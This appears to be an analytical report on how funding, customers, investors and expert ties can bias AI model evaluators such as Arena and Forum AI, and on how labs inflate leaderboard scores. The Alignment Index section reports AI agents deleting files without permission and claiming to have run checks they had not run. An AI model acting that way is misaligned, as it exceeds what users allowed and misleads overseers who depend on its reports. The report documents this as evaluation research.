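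Forum AI intends to sell to businesses as well as labs, and AIChief reports that companies using AI in lending, insurance and hiring are central to Brown's plans. A bad decision in those fields can lead to a lawsuit, so these buyers have a reason to pay for accurate criticism. Contractors that supply chatbots to federal agencies are another natural market, because the government demands neutral models. If such customers provided most of Forum AI's income, the company could more easily risk offending a lab.

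Forum AI is small for now. It launched with $3 million from investors, and some of its experts hold shares. If one lab paid it $50,000 a month, a year's payments would equal a fifth of what it raised at launch, and losing the contract could mean losing staff.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Testing Nonprofit Flags Reliability Gaps Amid Push for National Standards* (2025) calls Forum AI a nonprofit, evidently by mistake, since a nonprofit has no shares to give to experts or venture investors. The error matters because readers may trust a charity's warnings more than a vendor's. In the same article, Brown calls for independent auditing. This may well be needed, but a law requiring outside audits would also create customers for her company.

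### Arena's growth

Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It tested unreleased models for labs long before it had a product to sell. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the project, published the terms in March 2024. A lab could enter a model under an anonymous label, receive its rating privately and get a sample of up to 20% of the votes. By April 2025, Arena had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests.

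That month, the project became a company. LMArena admitted that it had not "fully worked out the business model", but said AI companies wanted neutral evaluation to speed up their development. Investors put in $100 million in May, and LMArena promised that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust".

LMArena launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. Labs, developers and other businesses get a detailed analysis of how LMArena's users judged a model, with agreed delivery dates. They also get representative samples of the feedback so they can check the analysis.

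Arena's annualised revenue more than tripled, from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January. In October they put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). That valuation is about 31 times the June revenue figure, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to keep growing fast.

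Annualised revenue is a recent period's income scaled up to a full year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Arena has not necessarily earned $100 million or signed contracts for that amount. Its chief executive acknowledges that the income depends on use and does not recur automatically. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says customers pay by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use. If labs halved their testing one month because they had no releases coming, the annualised figure would drop to $50 million even if Arena kept every customer. Sacra also infers from the speed of the growth that the early revenue came from a few large buyers, mainly leading labs and big enterprises.

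### What Arena gives away and what it charges for

A lab does not have to buy anything to get a publicly released model onto the leaderboard. When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate all such models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Arena also pays many model providers for access to their models.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets different rules for public and unreleased models. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes. Once its test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. A lab with an unreleased model receives the result privately and can withdraw the model early. It may also test several unreleased versions and choose which one to publish. If the lab releases a model it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

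The policy lists no price for private tests, but Sacra describes testing before release as part of what labs buy. The line between the free and paid services is therefore less clear for unreleased models than for public ones. This matters because a lab with a large budget can learn more about what voters like before its model gets a public score.

Members of the public do much of the work behind the product that Arena sells to labs. They vote on models' answers and in return get free use of advanced models. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of comparisons involve only public models and that every other comparison includes at least one, so unreleased models can supply up to 40% of the answers that visitors judge. In *$100M in eight months*, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who co-founded and runs Arena, reports more than 10 million visitors a month and 82 million votes in total. He compares the voting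 to democracy and says that it helps keep the platform free and independent.

Arena has begun to expand beyond evaluation with Max, a service that sends each prompt to the model likely to handle it best, based on past votes. Sacra expects such services to bring in steadier income than evaluations that labs order around a launch. That income could make Arena less dependent on labs, but Arena would then be directing business to some of the companies it ranks.

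### The Alignment Index

Arena published its Alignment Index on October 8, 2026, the day it announced the new funding. The index compares 27 models on alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. It draws on 90,000 real sessions with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a file system. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index covers three kinds of misconduct: doing things the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task that is unfinished.

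OpenAI's models took several top places in the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena found that alignment was improving from one generation to the next, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

Each model has about 3,300 sessions on average, so definitions probably affect the scores more than chance does, as in NewsBench. Logs can be used to confirm that an agent deleted a file, but someone still has to decide whether a request to tidy a folder gave it permission. People also choose which model to use and for what, so one model may be given riskier tasks than another unless Arena adjusts for the difference.

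The index takes Arena into grading safety. In its funding notice, the company said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that Arena was starting to fill that role. A lenient grade could do more harm for safety than for style, and the labs that would gain most from lenient safety grades are already Arena's customers.

### Training-data companies that publish rankings

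Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor mainly sell labs the work of people who write, label and grade training data. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts annualised revenue at $2 billion for Mercor and $1.5 billion for Scale, or 20 and 15 times Arena's. All three also publish rankings. Scale's SEAL leaderboards use private questions, and Mercor's APEX grades models on professional work such as law and investment banking. Companies this large can treat a ranking as a marketing expense. But a ranking that shows models failing at expert work also gives labs a reason to buy more expert data.

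Surge AI launched a ranking called Antidote in 2026, along with a long attack on Arena. Antidote's graders are experts who judge answers in their own fields, using questions from their own past work. They check citations, run code and may spend hours on a single response. Surge says Arena's voters decide in about two seconds and reward length, formatting, emojis and flattery. In one comparison from Arena's data, an answer offering a five-year plan for turning $1,200 into $12 billion beat one that said this was mathematically impossible.

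The example is damning, but Surge chose it, and a handful of examples cannot establish how often voters are wrong. Surge also competes with Arena for the labs' budgets. If labs accept that only careful experts can judge an answer, they will need more of the labour that Surge sells. Antidote may still be the better test, because an expert who knows how a problem turned out has information that an ordinary voter lacks.

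Companies that supply other kinds of human data have made similar moves. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, ranks 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour related to honesty, manipulation and other aspects of alignment. An AI judge scored the models in 904 scenarios, and the researchers checked its scores against those of human judges, whose time Prolific sells.

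A data supplier that ranks its own customers has a conflict of interest that Arena lacks. It may know which labs bought its data, and its experts' tastes can shape both the training material and the grades. A model could rank first because it is better or because it learned from the same kind of people who now grade it.

### Comparisons for buyers of models

Artificial Analysis compares AI models for businesses that choose and run them. According to Sacra, it does its own tests of ability, price, speed and response delay, and shows the results side by side. For a simple task, a bank might choose a model that scores slightly lower than another but costs a fifth as much. The company sells subscriptions to more detailed research and does private testing for AI companies, so part of its income comes from the businesses it compares.

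Customers who pay for help choosing a model want the comparison to be right, since a bad choice costs them money. They can also check much of it. A business that buys a model for its speed will soon notice if it is slow. Most buyers would find it harder to notice that a chatbot is less balanced than its grade suggests, and most would probably pay less to find out.

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one connection, ranks models partly by how much developers use them. Usage is harder to dismiss than a vote because developers usually pay for it, but a model can gain usage through low prices as well as good answers.

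### Whether neutrality pays

The evaluators' best defence of selling to labs is that they have a commercial reason to stay neutral. If people learned that a ranking was for sale, they would stop believing it, and first place would be worthless even to the lab that had bought it. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) argues that selling the top rank, even for a nine-figure sum, would destroy the value of Arena's business. Sacra also regards neutrality as a structural part of the business model, since labs would have less use for an evaluator they thought others could buy.

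The arithmetic supports this for an outright sale. Suppose a lab offered Arena $100 million for first place, and exposure would wipe out the company's entire $3.1 billion value. Arena should refuse if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 3.2% (100 divided by 3,100). The real chance is almost certainly higher, because staff at both companies would know about the deal and the lab's rivals would study the votes.

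Concern for reputation is a good defence against selling first place but a poor one against small favours that can be defended on technical grounds. Suppose a lab that spends $10 million a year hints that it may leave, and Arena could please it by slightly changing how it adjusts votes for the length of answers. Because Arena could justify the change technically, the chance of a ruinous scandal might be one in a thousand. The expected loss would then be $3.1 million, much less than the lab pays in a year. Staff may also introduce such favours without realising it, in which case they would not weigh the risk at all.

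The argument is stronger when outsiders can catch favouritism. Arena has done more than many evaluators to make that possible by publishing its ranking software, releasing part of its data and keeping a public log of changes to its method. But the public cannot inspect the results that Arena shares only with labs, and more data would not resolve a dispute over what counts as balance.

Customers must also be willing to leave an evaluator they no longer trust. Surge quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that some teams had built models that were better on Arena rather than better overall, and says leading figures had made such complaints for a year. Arena's revenue rose steeply anyway. This is only indirect evidence, because the critics mostly said Arena's ranking was shallow and easy to game, not that it was for sale. Still, it suggests that labs will pay for tests on a platform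 that many of their own researchers dislike, perhaps because they cannot ignore a ranking that rivals advertise and customers read.

Concern for reputation also restrains an evaluator only if its income depends on public trust. A lab that buys Arena's private analysis wants to know what users prefer, and it might keep buying even if the public stopped believing the leaderboard. A lab could also buy Forum AI's training data because it improves a chatbot, whatever anyone thinks of NewsBench. The more an evaluator earns from such products, the less it would lose by damaging its reputation as a judge.

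Rivalry among the paying labs provides some protection against favouritism, since each would object if the evaluator favoured another. This works best when several customers are of similar size and the evaluator could survive losing any one of them. But no customer has a reason to object to a test that is too easy for all of them. If an evaluator loosened its definition of balance and every lab's score rose from about 80% to about 95%, the ranking might not change. The labs would be pleased, and the public would overestimate how balanced chatbots were.

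## How customers, investors and experts can sway a grade

Customer capture occurs when an evaluator drifts, intentionally or not, towards the interests of the customers it depends on. Investors and experts can bias a grade in much the same way. Arena and Forum AI both have ties to AI companies, but there is no public evidence that either has changed a grade because of those ties. This is only mildly reassuring, because slight favouritism in a subjective grade would be hard to spot.

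### What a harsh grade costs

Accountants have had this problem for much longer. American law requires publicly traded companies to have an outside auditor check their accounts, but each company pays for its own audit and its managers have a large say in who does it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that real independence is virtually impossible under these rules. They cite research that found companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether the fear of losing a client makes audits worse.

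An invented example gives a sense of the incentive. An evaluator earns $10 million a year, $3 million of it from one lab. It believes that a harsh public grade would make the lab 30 percentage points less likely to renew, so the expected loss is 30% of $3 million, or $0.9 million. If softening the grade would avoid that loss, and exposure would cost the evaluator $5 million in other business, softening pays whenever

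chance of exposure × $5 million < $0.9 million

which means whenever the chance of exposure is below 18%.

The threshold depends heavily on how many customers the evaluator has and how long they stay. If no customer paid more than $500,000, the evaluator would expect to lose at most $150,000 by offending one, and softening a grade would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 3%. If the large lab would otherwise stay for three years, the expected loss would be $2.7 million and the threshold would be 54%.

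Arena may be closer to the evaluator with one big customer, because its early revenue probably came from a few large buyers. How much each customer pays is not public. In *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises*, Sacra expects Arena's newer tests of AI agents to spread its income across more customers.

An evaluator that inflates a subjective grade for a customer is unlikely to be caught, because an outsider would have to show both that the grade was too generous and that the customer was the reason. Suppose the evaluator grades 500 answers and passes 15 borderline ones it would otherwise have failed, which raises the customer's score by three points. If honest graders differ on 14% of answers, someone who rechecked 50 at random would find one or two of the 15 hidden among about seven ordinary disagreements. Exposure would probably take a leaked message or a former employee willing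 to talk.

The people who decide on a grade may also care less about a scandal than their company does. Moore and colleagues point out that a large accounting firm can survive losing a client, but the loss may badly hurt the career of the partner who manages that client's account. The partner would feel the loss at once, whereas a scandal might come years later or not at all. Similarly, an evaluator's account manager could lose a bonus this year over a harsh grade, but might have changed jobs by the time anyone discovered a lenient one.

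The example leaves out ordinary honesty, which stops many people from doing things that would make them money. The 30-point drop is also a guess, since nobody appears to have published data on how labs treat evaluators that grade them harshly. Some labs may value a critic and renew its contract.

### Capture without intent

The calculation assumes that someone weighs the benefits and risks of softening a grade. Moore and colleagues think that auditors rarely do this and that most of their biased judgments are sincere. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it.

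Auditors may slide into serious misconduct one step at a time. An auditor might first let a client keep an accounting practice that is only just permissible. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. After a few years, the auditor is helping to hide a clear violation. An evaluator of AI models might similarly accept a lab's argument that an answer is balanced if it gives the opposing view one sentence. When a later model gives that view only half a sentence, the evaluator has to either pass it or explain why last year's standard was too loose.

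Moore and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that their clients have prepared. An evaluator is in a similar position if it lets a lab propose topics, rubric changes or settings for running the lab's model.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, although no real client stood to gain or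 lose.

The gap is modest. The auditors also estimated what the correct accounting would be, and those estimates differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. But the auditors had good reason to watch for bias, because the consent form mentioned it and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing the energy company Enron.

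In another experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million. At the end, the advisers gave private estimates and earned extra money if they came within $3 million of the professors' figure. The sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Most advisers recognised that their role had affected them, but they greatly underestimated how much.

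The researchers paid some advisers a fixed fee and others according to how well their client did or how pleased the client was. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates, though with only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator can't remove bias just by giving its graders fixed salaries and keeping them away from the sales team. Graders may favour a lab because they think of it as the client. Hiding which labs are customers would help, although graders who follow the industry could often guess.

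Mark Nelson, an accounting scholar, argued that people should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform and that the industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's. Data on AI evaluators is even scarcer, so the same disagreement is likely to recur over them.

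If most bias is sincere, looking for written proof of it will usually fail. At hearings in 2000, American regulators hoped to find an email or memo in which an auditor admitted to favouring a client. The accounting firms responded that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that auditors who believe their own judgments will never write such a memo. This is plausible, but it also means that a lack of documents is not evidence either way about an evaluator's bias. A better test would compare the grades an evaluator gives its customers with those it gives other labs, and check whether graders without a stake find the same difference. Outsiders can run this test only if the evaluator discloses who its customers are.

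### Access, review and advice

Labs control access to their unreleased models. An evaluator that gets a model early can publish a grade on launch day, when buyers and journalists are most interested. A lab can stop granting this access without giving a reason, so outsiders would not know if it was punishing the evaluator for a harsh grade.

Arena also depends on unreleased models to attract the public, and it advertises early access to them. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit" before its release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). If a leading lab took its unreleased models elsewhere, Arena would lose both income and some of its appeal to voters. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that private tests for the labs on the public leaderboard can look like a conflict of interest even if the scoring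 is sound. There is no public evidence that a lab has threatened to withdraw models from Arena over a score.

Labs can also influence a grade by reviewing a draft of the report. Evaluators have good reasons to share one, since the lab may know that a test ran on the wrong version of its model or that the report reveals a security flaw. OpenAI and Google disputed the Washington Post's results after publication, but a lab that sees a draft can object while the evaluator can still change the grade.

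Letting a lab contest its results can distort its score even if every correction is right. Suppose its model gives 200 bad answers out of 1,000. An AI judge wrongly passes 40 of them and wrongly fails 40 good ones, so it still reports the correct total of 200 failures. The lab reviews the failures and persuades the evaluator to reverse 30 of the 40 wrong ones, but it has no reason to mention the 40 bad answers that passed. The published failure rate falls from 20% to 17%, although both sides acted honestly. The evaluator could avoid this by rechecking an equal share of the passes, but that costs money and is likely to annoy the lab.

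Selling advice can also give auditors a reason to please their clients. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from consulting and other non-audit work, according to Moore and colleagues. Some firms offered cheap audits in the hope of selling more profitable services later, so they stood to lose much more than the audit fee if they angered a client. Moore and colleagues cite several studies that found high consulting fees biased auditors, and several others that dispute this. Defenders of providing both services argued that an auditor who also advises a company understands its finances better.

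Forum AI, which sells training data as well as grades, could face the same temptation. If it sold a lab a $200,000 evaluation and $2 million of data, a harsh grade would put both contracts at risk. HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, a conference profile, describes Forum AI as helping labs, businesses and government contractors meet new requirements on bias, neutrality and accuracy. A company that advises a contractor on meeting a neutrality requirement will find it awkward to report later that the contractor's chatbot isn't neutral. Forum AI could argue, much like the accountants, that experts who know exactly where a model goes wrong are best placed to help fix it. No public evidence shows that it has graded a data customer leniently.

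### Investors with stakes in labs

Several of Arena's investors also own, or have owned, shares in labs. The venture capital firm Lightspeed's web page *Arena* lists its co-founder Ravi Mhatre among the partners responsible for its stake. Its page *Anthropic* also lists him for that investment, which dates from 2024. *Lightspeed Announces Lead Investment in Anthropic's $3.5B Series E Financing* (Mhatre, Chahal and Duesterhoeft, 2025) says the firm was leading a later Anthropic funding round. Lightspeed has also invested in the French lab Mistral.

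Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led Arena's October 2026 funding round. Khosla Ventures invested in OpenAI in 2019, according to the firm's *OpenAI*, and its founder, Vinod Khosla, has put the amount at $50 million (Fortune, 2023). Salesforce Ventures, which joined the Arena round, had also taken part in an Anthropic round that Lightspeed led, according to Fenwick, Lightspeed's law firm on that deal.

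An investor in an evaluator normally wants its grades to be trusted, because trust makes the company more valuable. But a stake in a lab can be worth far more. For example, a fund might own 10% of a $3 billion evaluator and 1% of a $500 billion lab. If a generous grade raised the lab's value by 0.1%, the fund would gain $5 million. If the same grade cost the evaluator 1% of its value, the fund would lose $3 million. A single grade would rarely move a lab's value that much, and a minority investor can't dictate a score. An investor could more easily influence the evaluator's general direction, for instance by encouraging it to sell more to labs.

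Arena's investors have partly opposing interests, which gives some protection against their influence. The Alignment Index placed OpenAI's models near the top and Anthropic's best model sixth. That suited Khosla Ventures, which backs OpenAI, better than Lightspeed, which backs Anthropic, and both had just invested in Arena. The result isn't evidence that either firm influenced it. The protection is limited, because investors in rival labs may all prefer tests that make AI look safe and useful.

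Arena's chairman and co-founder, Ion Stoica, has a similar tie. He also co-founded Databricks, as Constantin notes. Databricks sells data and AI software and has released its own language models.

TechCrunch's *Equity podcast* (2026) says that the companies Arena ranks are also its backers. If "backers" means shareholders, this does not match the investors that Arena has named. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* lists venture firms and the University of California's investment arm, and reports of the October round do not add a major lab to that list. The podcast may have meant that labs are customers, or that they share investors with Arena.

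Investors also promote the evaluators they back. Felicis, which led Arena's January 2026 round, wrote that businesses, consumers and labs all see Arena as the most reliable independent signal of what models can do. In the same announcement, it said that the world's leading model developers were using Arena's paid product. Felicis may well believe both statements, but as an investor it benefits if others believe the first.

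Forum AI has a more direct tie to an AI company: Axios reported that the venture fund of Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, took part in Forum AI's $3 million launch round. Perplexity competes for people who ask AI about the news. NewsBench did not include Perplexity, so its alarming headline about rival chatbots could drive some of their users to Perplexity.

Perplexity's absence from NewsBench may have an innocent explanation, since Forum AI says it chose four of the most-used chatbots in America, and Perplexity has far fewer users than ChatGPT. There is no evidence that the fund had any say in the choice. But Forum AI called NewsBench "an independent audit" in its announcement without mentioning the investment. In an earlier post, Forum AI promised independence from "the AI companies whose models are being evaluated". Perplexity's stake doesn't break that promise as worded, because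 NewsBench didn't evaluate Perplexity.

NewsBench also left out Meta's chatbot, and both founders of Forum AI used to work at Meta. Moore and colleagues worry about auditors who take jobs with their clients, because working for the same employer makes people see each other as colleagues. That could also apply to former employees. Again, there is no evidence that the founders' ties to Meta caused the omission.

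Brown had also been advising TollBit when Forum AI launched, according to Axios. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for using their content. A rubric that rewards chatbots for citing respected news outlets could increase demand for those publishers' content. Many people with no stake in TollBit would write the same rubric, because a chatbot that relies on good reporting is usually more accurate.

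### When a lab buys in

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the training-data company Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, moved to cut back or end their work with the company. Labs show a data supplier which skills they are trying to improve, and Google and OpenAI had reason not to share this with a company nearly half owned by a rival.

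The reaction to Meta's purchase shows that labs will leave a supplier over its ownership without waiting for proof of harm. This supports the argument that evaluators have a commercial reason to stay neutral. But the labs were protecting their secrets, which a lenient evaluator would not threaten. There is also no public evidence that Scale's rankings favoured Meta's models.

OpenAI agreed in 2026 to buy Promptfoo, whose software helps developers test AI applications for security flaws and other failures. Developers can also use it to compare OpenAI's models with others, so OpenAI now has an interest in what the standard tests include. But Promptfoo is mainly a tool that customers run themselves, not a public grader of OpenAI's competitors, and because it is open source, users can inspect and change the tests.

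The prospect of being acquired could influence an evaluation startup long before any deal. Venture investors need to sell their shares eventually, and labs are among the most likely buyers. A founder who hopes for an offer from a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the lab has never been a customer. Outsiders would find this influence especially hard to trace because no money has changed hands.

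### Forum AI's experts

Forum AI pays some of its experts and has given others shares, and some take part because they hope chatbots will cite them. Axios reported these arrangements and later corrected its story, which had not made clear that some experts were paid. Which experts fall into which group is not public.

Fees, shares and the hope of being quoted by chatbots give experts different incentives. An expert who is paid a fee may want Forum AI to invite them back, so they depend on it more than on any lab. An expert who owns shares gains if the company grows, and it plans to grow partly by selling to labs. If the company's value rose from $20 million to $500 million, a 0.1% stake would go from $20,000 to $500,000, assuming no new shares were issued. Experts who want chatbots to quote them depend most directly on labs, since labs decide which sources their models use. These experts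 may avoid offending a lab even though no one pays them.

Some experts have had ties to companies whose models are graded. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* names former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers among those involved at the launch. Summers sat on OpenAI's board from late 2023 to late 2025. ChatGPT's mixed results on NewsBench do not suggest favouritism towards OpenAI, and no public evidence shows that Summers influenced them.

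Forum AI's institutional partners include think tanks that take positions on issues on which it grades AI models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies campaigned against the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, while scholars at the Carnegie Endowment defended it. Having both as partners is better than having one, and people who argue about a subject professionally often know the strongest arguments on each side. But two opposing think tanks do not represent every serious view.

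Forum AI argues that its experts' fame protects its grades, because people who have spent decades building their reputations are "materially harder" to pressure quietly than anonymous graders. The argument has some merit. A former secretary of state doesn't much need a startup's fees and could resign publicly if the company misused their name. Journalists would cover that resignation, while few people would notice if an anonymous grader quit.

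Reputation is a weaker check on experts when nobody can connect them to a grade. A book reviewer signs the review and has to defend it, but NewsBench's verdicts on Claude and Grok came from AI judges, and no expert signed them. If a verdict was too lenient, each expert could truthfully say that the panel, the staff or the judge was responsible. Experts would have more at stake if Forum AI published their individual grades, but some might then refuse to take part.

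An expert's judgment can also depend on whose good opinion they need. The panel at launch included the conservative commentator Scott Jennings and the former Republican House Speaker Kevin McCarthy. Such people may lose standing if they appear to abandon their side, so they have a strong reason to object to a rubric that treats it unfairly. Their audiences are much less likely to notice if they go easy on an AI company.

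Famous people also tend to have more outside interests than obscure ones. They sit on boards, advise companies and give paid speeches, and technology companies can afford to hire them. An anonymous grader paid by the hour may have no such ties but may depend more on the job.

Research on auditors gives Forum AI's argument little support. Moore and colleagues report mixed findings on whether large, well-known firms resist pressure from clients better than small ones do. In the 2010 experiment, age and experience had no detectable effect on how auditors judged the five cases. Those auditors were mostly young and none was a public figure, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how former cabinet members would grade. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether famous experts grade AI models more independently than others.

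Even an expert who resists all pressure can't protect a grade if the company rejects the expert's judgment. Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards. The group objected to Enron's accounts, but the firm's senior managers overruled it.

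## How labs can raise a score without improving the model

A lab can get a flattering grade even from an evaluator that resists all pressure. It can collect several honest grades and publish the best one, or it can train its model to please the grader. Either can be gaming, which means raising a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Picking the best grade is simpler because it doesn't require changing the model.

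### The best of several scores

Rating shopping, a practice better known from credit ratings, means getting several grades and publishing or buying only the most favourable. Suppose a chatbot deserves 80 out of 100 for balance and three evaluators grade it. Their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of each evaluator's scores would fall between 75 and 85. On average, the best of the three scores is 84.2. A reader who sees only that score will overestimate the chatbot by about four points, even though every evaluator was honest.

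If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

expected best score = true score + c × standard deviation of the errors

where c depends only on how many scores the lab can choose from.

| Scores to choose from | c | Excess if errors are 5 points | Excess if errors are 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
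| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 22.5 |

The first few extra scores help the most, and they matter even more when a certificate has a pass mark. If the pass mark is 85, the chatbot that deserves 80 has a 16% chance of passing with one evaluator and a 40% chance with at least one of three.

A lab gains less from shopping among evaluators when they make the same mistakes, as they might if they all used the same AI judge. If the three evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the excess would fall from 4.2 points to about 3. But evaluators also define subjective qualities differently, and when the definitions are far apart, a lab can get a higher score by choosing the favorable one, with little help from random error. For example, OpenAI's models looked fairly balanced in Anthropic's test and very one-sided in the Washington Post's.

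There is no public evidence that a lab has bought several private grades of a model's balance and hidden the worse ones. Private reports would leave little trace, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to how often this happens. Much more is known about labs that gave one evaluator many versions of a model.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a lab tests before choosing which version to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) attributed 27 private variants on Arena to Meta before its Llama 4 release. If a lab tests 27 equally good variants and each rating has an error of 10 points, the top-scoring one will look about 20 points better than it is.

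Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a lab whose models Arena ranks, and others at universities including Princeton and Stanford. They disclose that some of them had submitted models to Arena, and say they began the project after noticing that Arena was showing voters one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. Cohere had a commercial interest in discrediting a ranking that its larger rivals led, but it also had data that outsiders lacked, because its models received Arena's prompts.

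The researchers assembled about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most came from data Arena had published. They added the leaderboard's history, about 197,000 prompts sent to Cohere's models, and 5,800 comparisons they collected from the website in early 2025. In those comparisons, they recorded the unnamed models' answers about their identity and used them to attribute private variants to labs. These answers sometimes name the wrong maker, so the counts are estimates, but Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply.

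Google came second with 10 variants. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing its total to 43. The researchers found no variants from academic labs. The abstract of the later NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider".

The team also tested the effect of selection directly by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. A gap this size is ordinary luck, but a lab that publishes only the higher score benefits from it. When the team submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release,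 they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

A simulation in the paper is much less convincing. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

### Unequal data

Private variants also give a lab data, since every vote on a variant shows the lab a real user's question. A lab that runs its own model for Arena can keep every prompt the model receives. Developers whose models another company hosts could ask for at most 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3%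 for a model from Reka, a small startup.

Old prompts help a lab prepare for new ones because some are repeated. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

The team trained three copies of a Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena, to estimate how much that data helped. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7% and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

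The researchers concluded that the data had taught the model to do well on Arena without making it better in general. Their evidence for the general claim is weaker than their evidence about Arena. Practice at answering people's questions is unlikely to teach a model many new facts, so the model could have improved at conversation even though its score on a knowledge test stayed flat. A better check would have had people compare the three copies' answers to questions from outside Arena.

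The paper also criticizes how Arena retires models. Arena had officially retired 47, but the paper found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models studied, including 89% of the fully open-source models and 80% of the proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on old questions while its rivals are tested on new ones. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the ranking.

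### Arena's reply

Arena first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the version a lab releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed because this response missed the paper's point. A lab that sees 27 private scores can release the version that scored highest, and Arena will then publish that score.

In a later, more detailed reply, Arena fairly objected that the simulated gain of 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' ratings would spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough check supports a number of that size. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of wins is worth about seven rating points. With 3,000 votes, luck moves the share of wins by about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 rating points, and the best of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too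 high. With 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, the best of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

Arena added that the bias disappears as new users vote. New votes do remove the part of the bias that comes from luck, but this takes time. If Arena pooled 1,000 private votes that were 22 points too favourable with 2,000 new ones, the rating would still be about 7 points too high. After 10,000 new votes, it would be 2 points too high. The score is least reliable in the days after a launch, when journalists and buyers follow it most closely.

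A few points can also matter a great deal near the top. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports a ranking from early September 2026 in which no more than 15 points separated the ten best models. A gain of 11 points would have brought the eighth model, with 1,494, level with the second, with 1,505. Arena treats scores within the margin of error as ties, but a lab's marketing department may present them as real differences.

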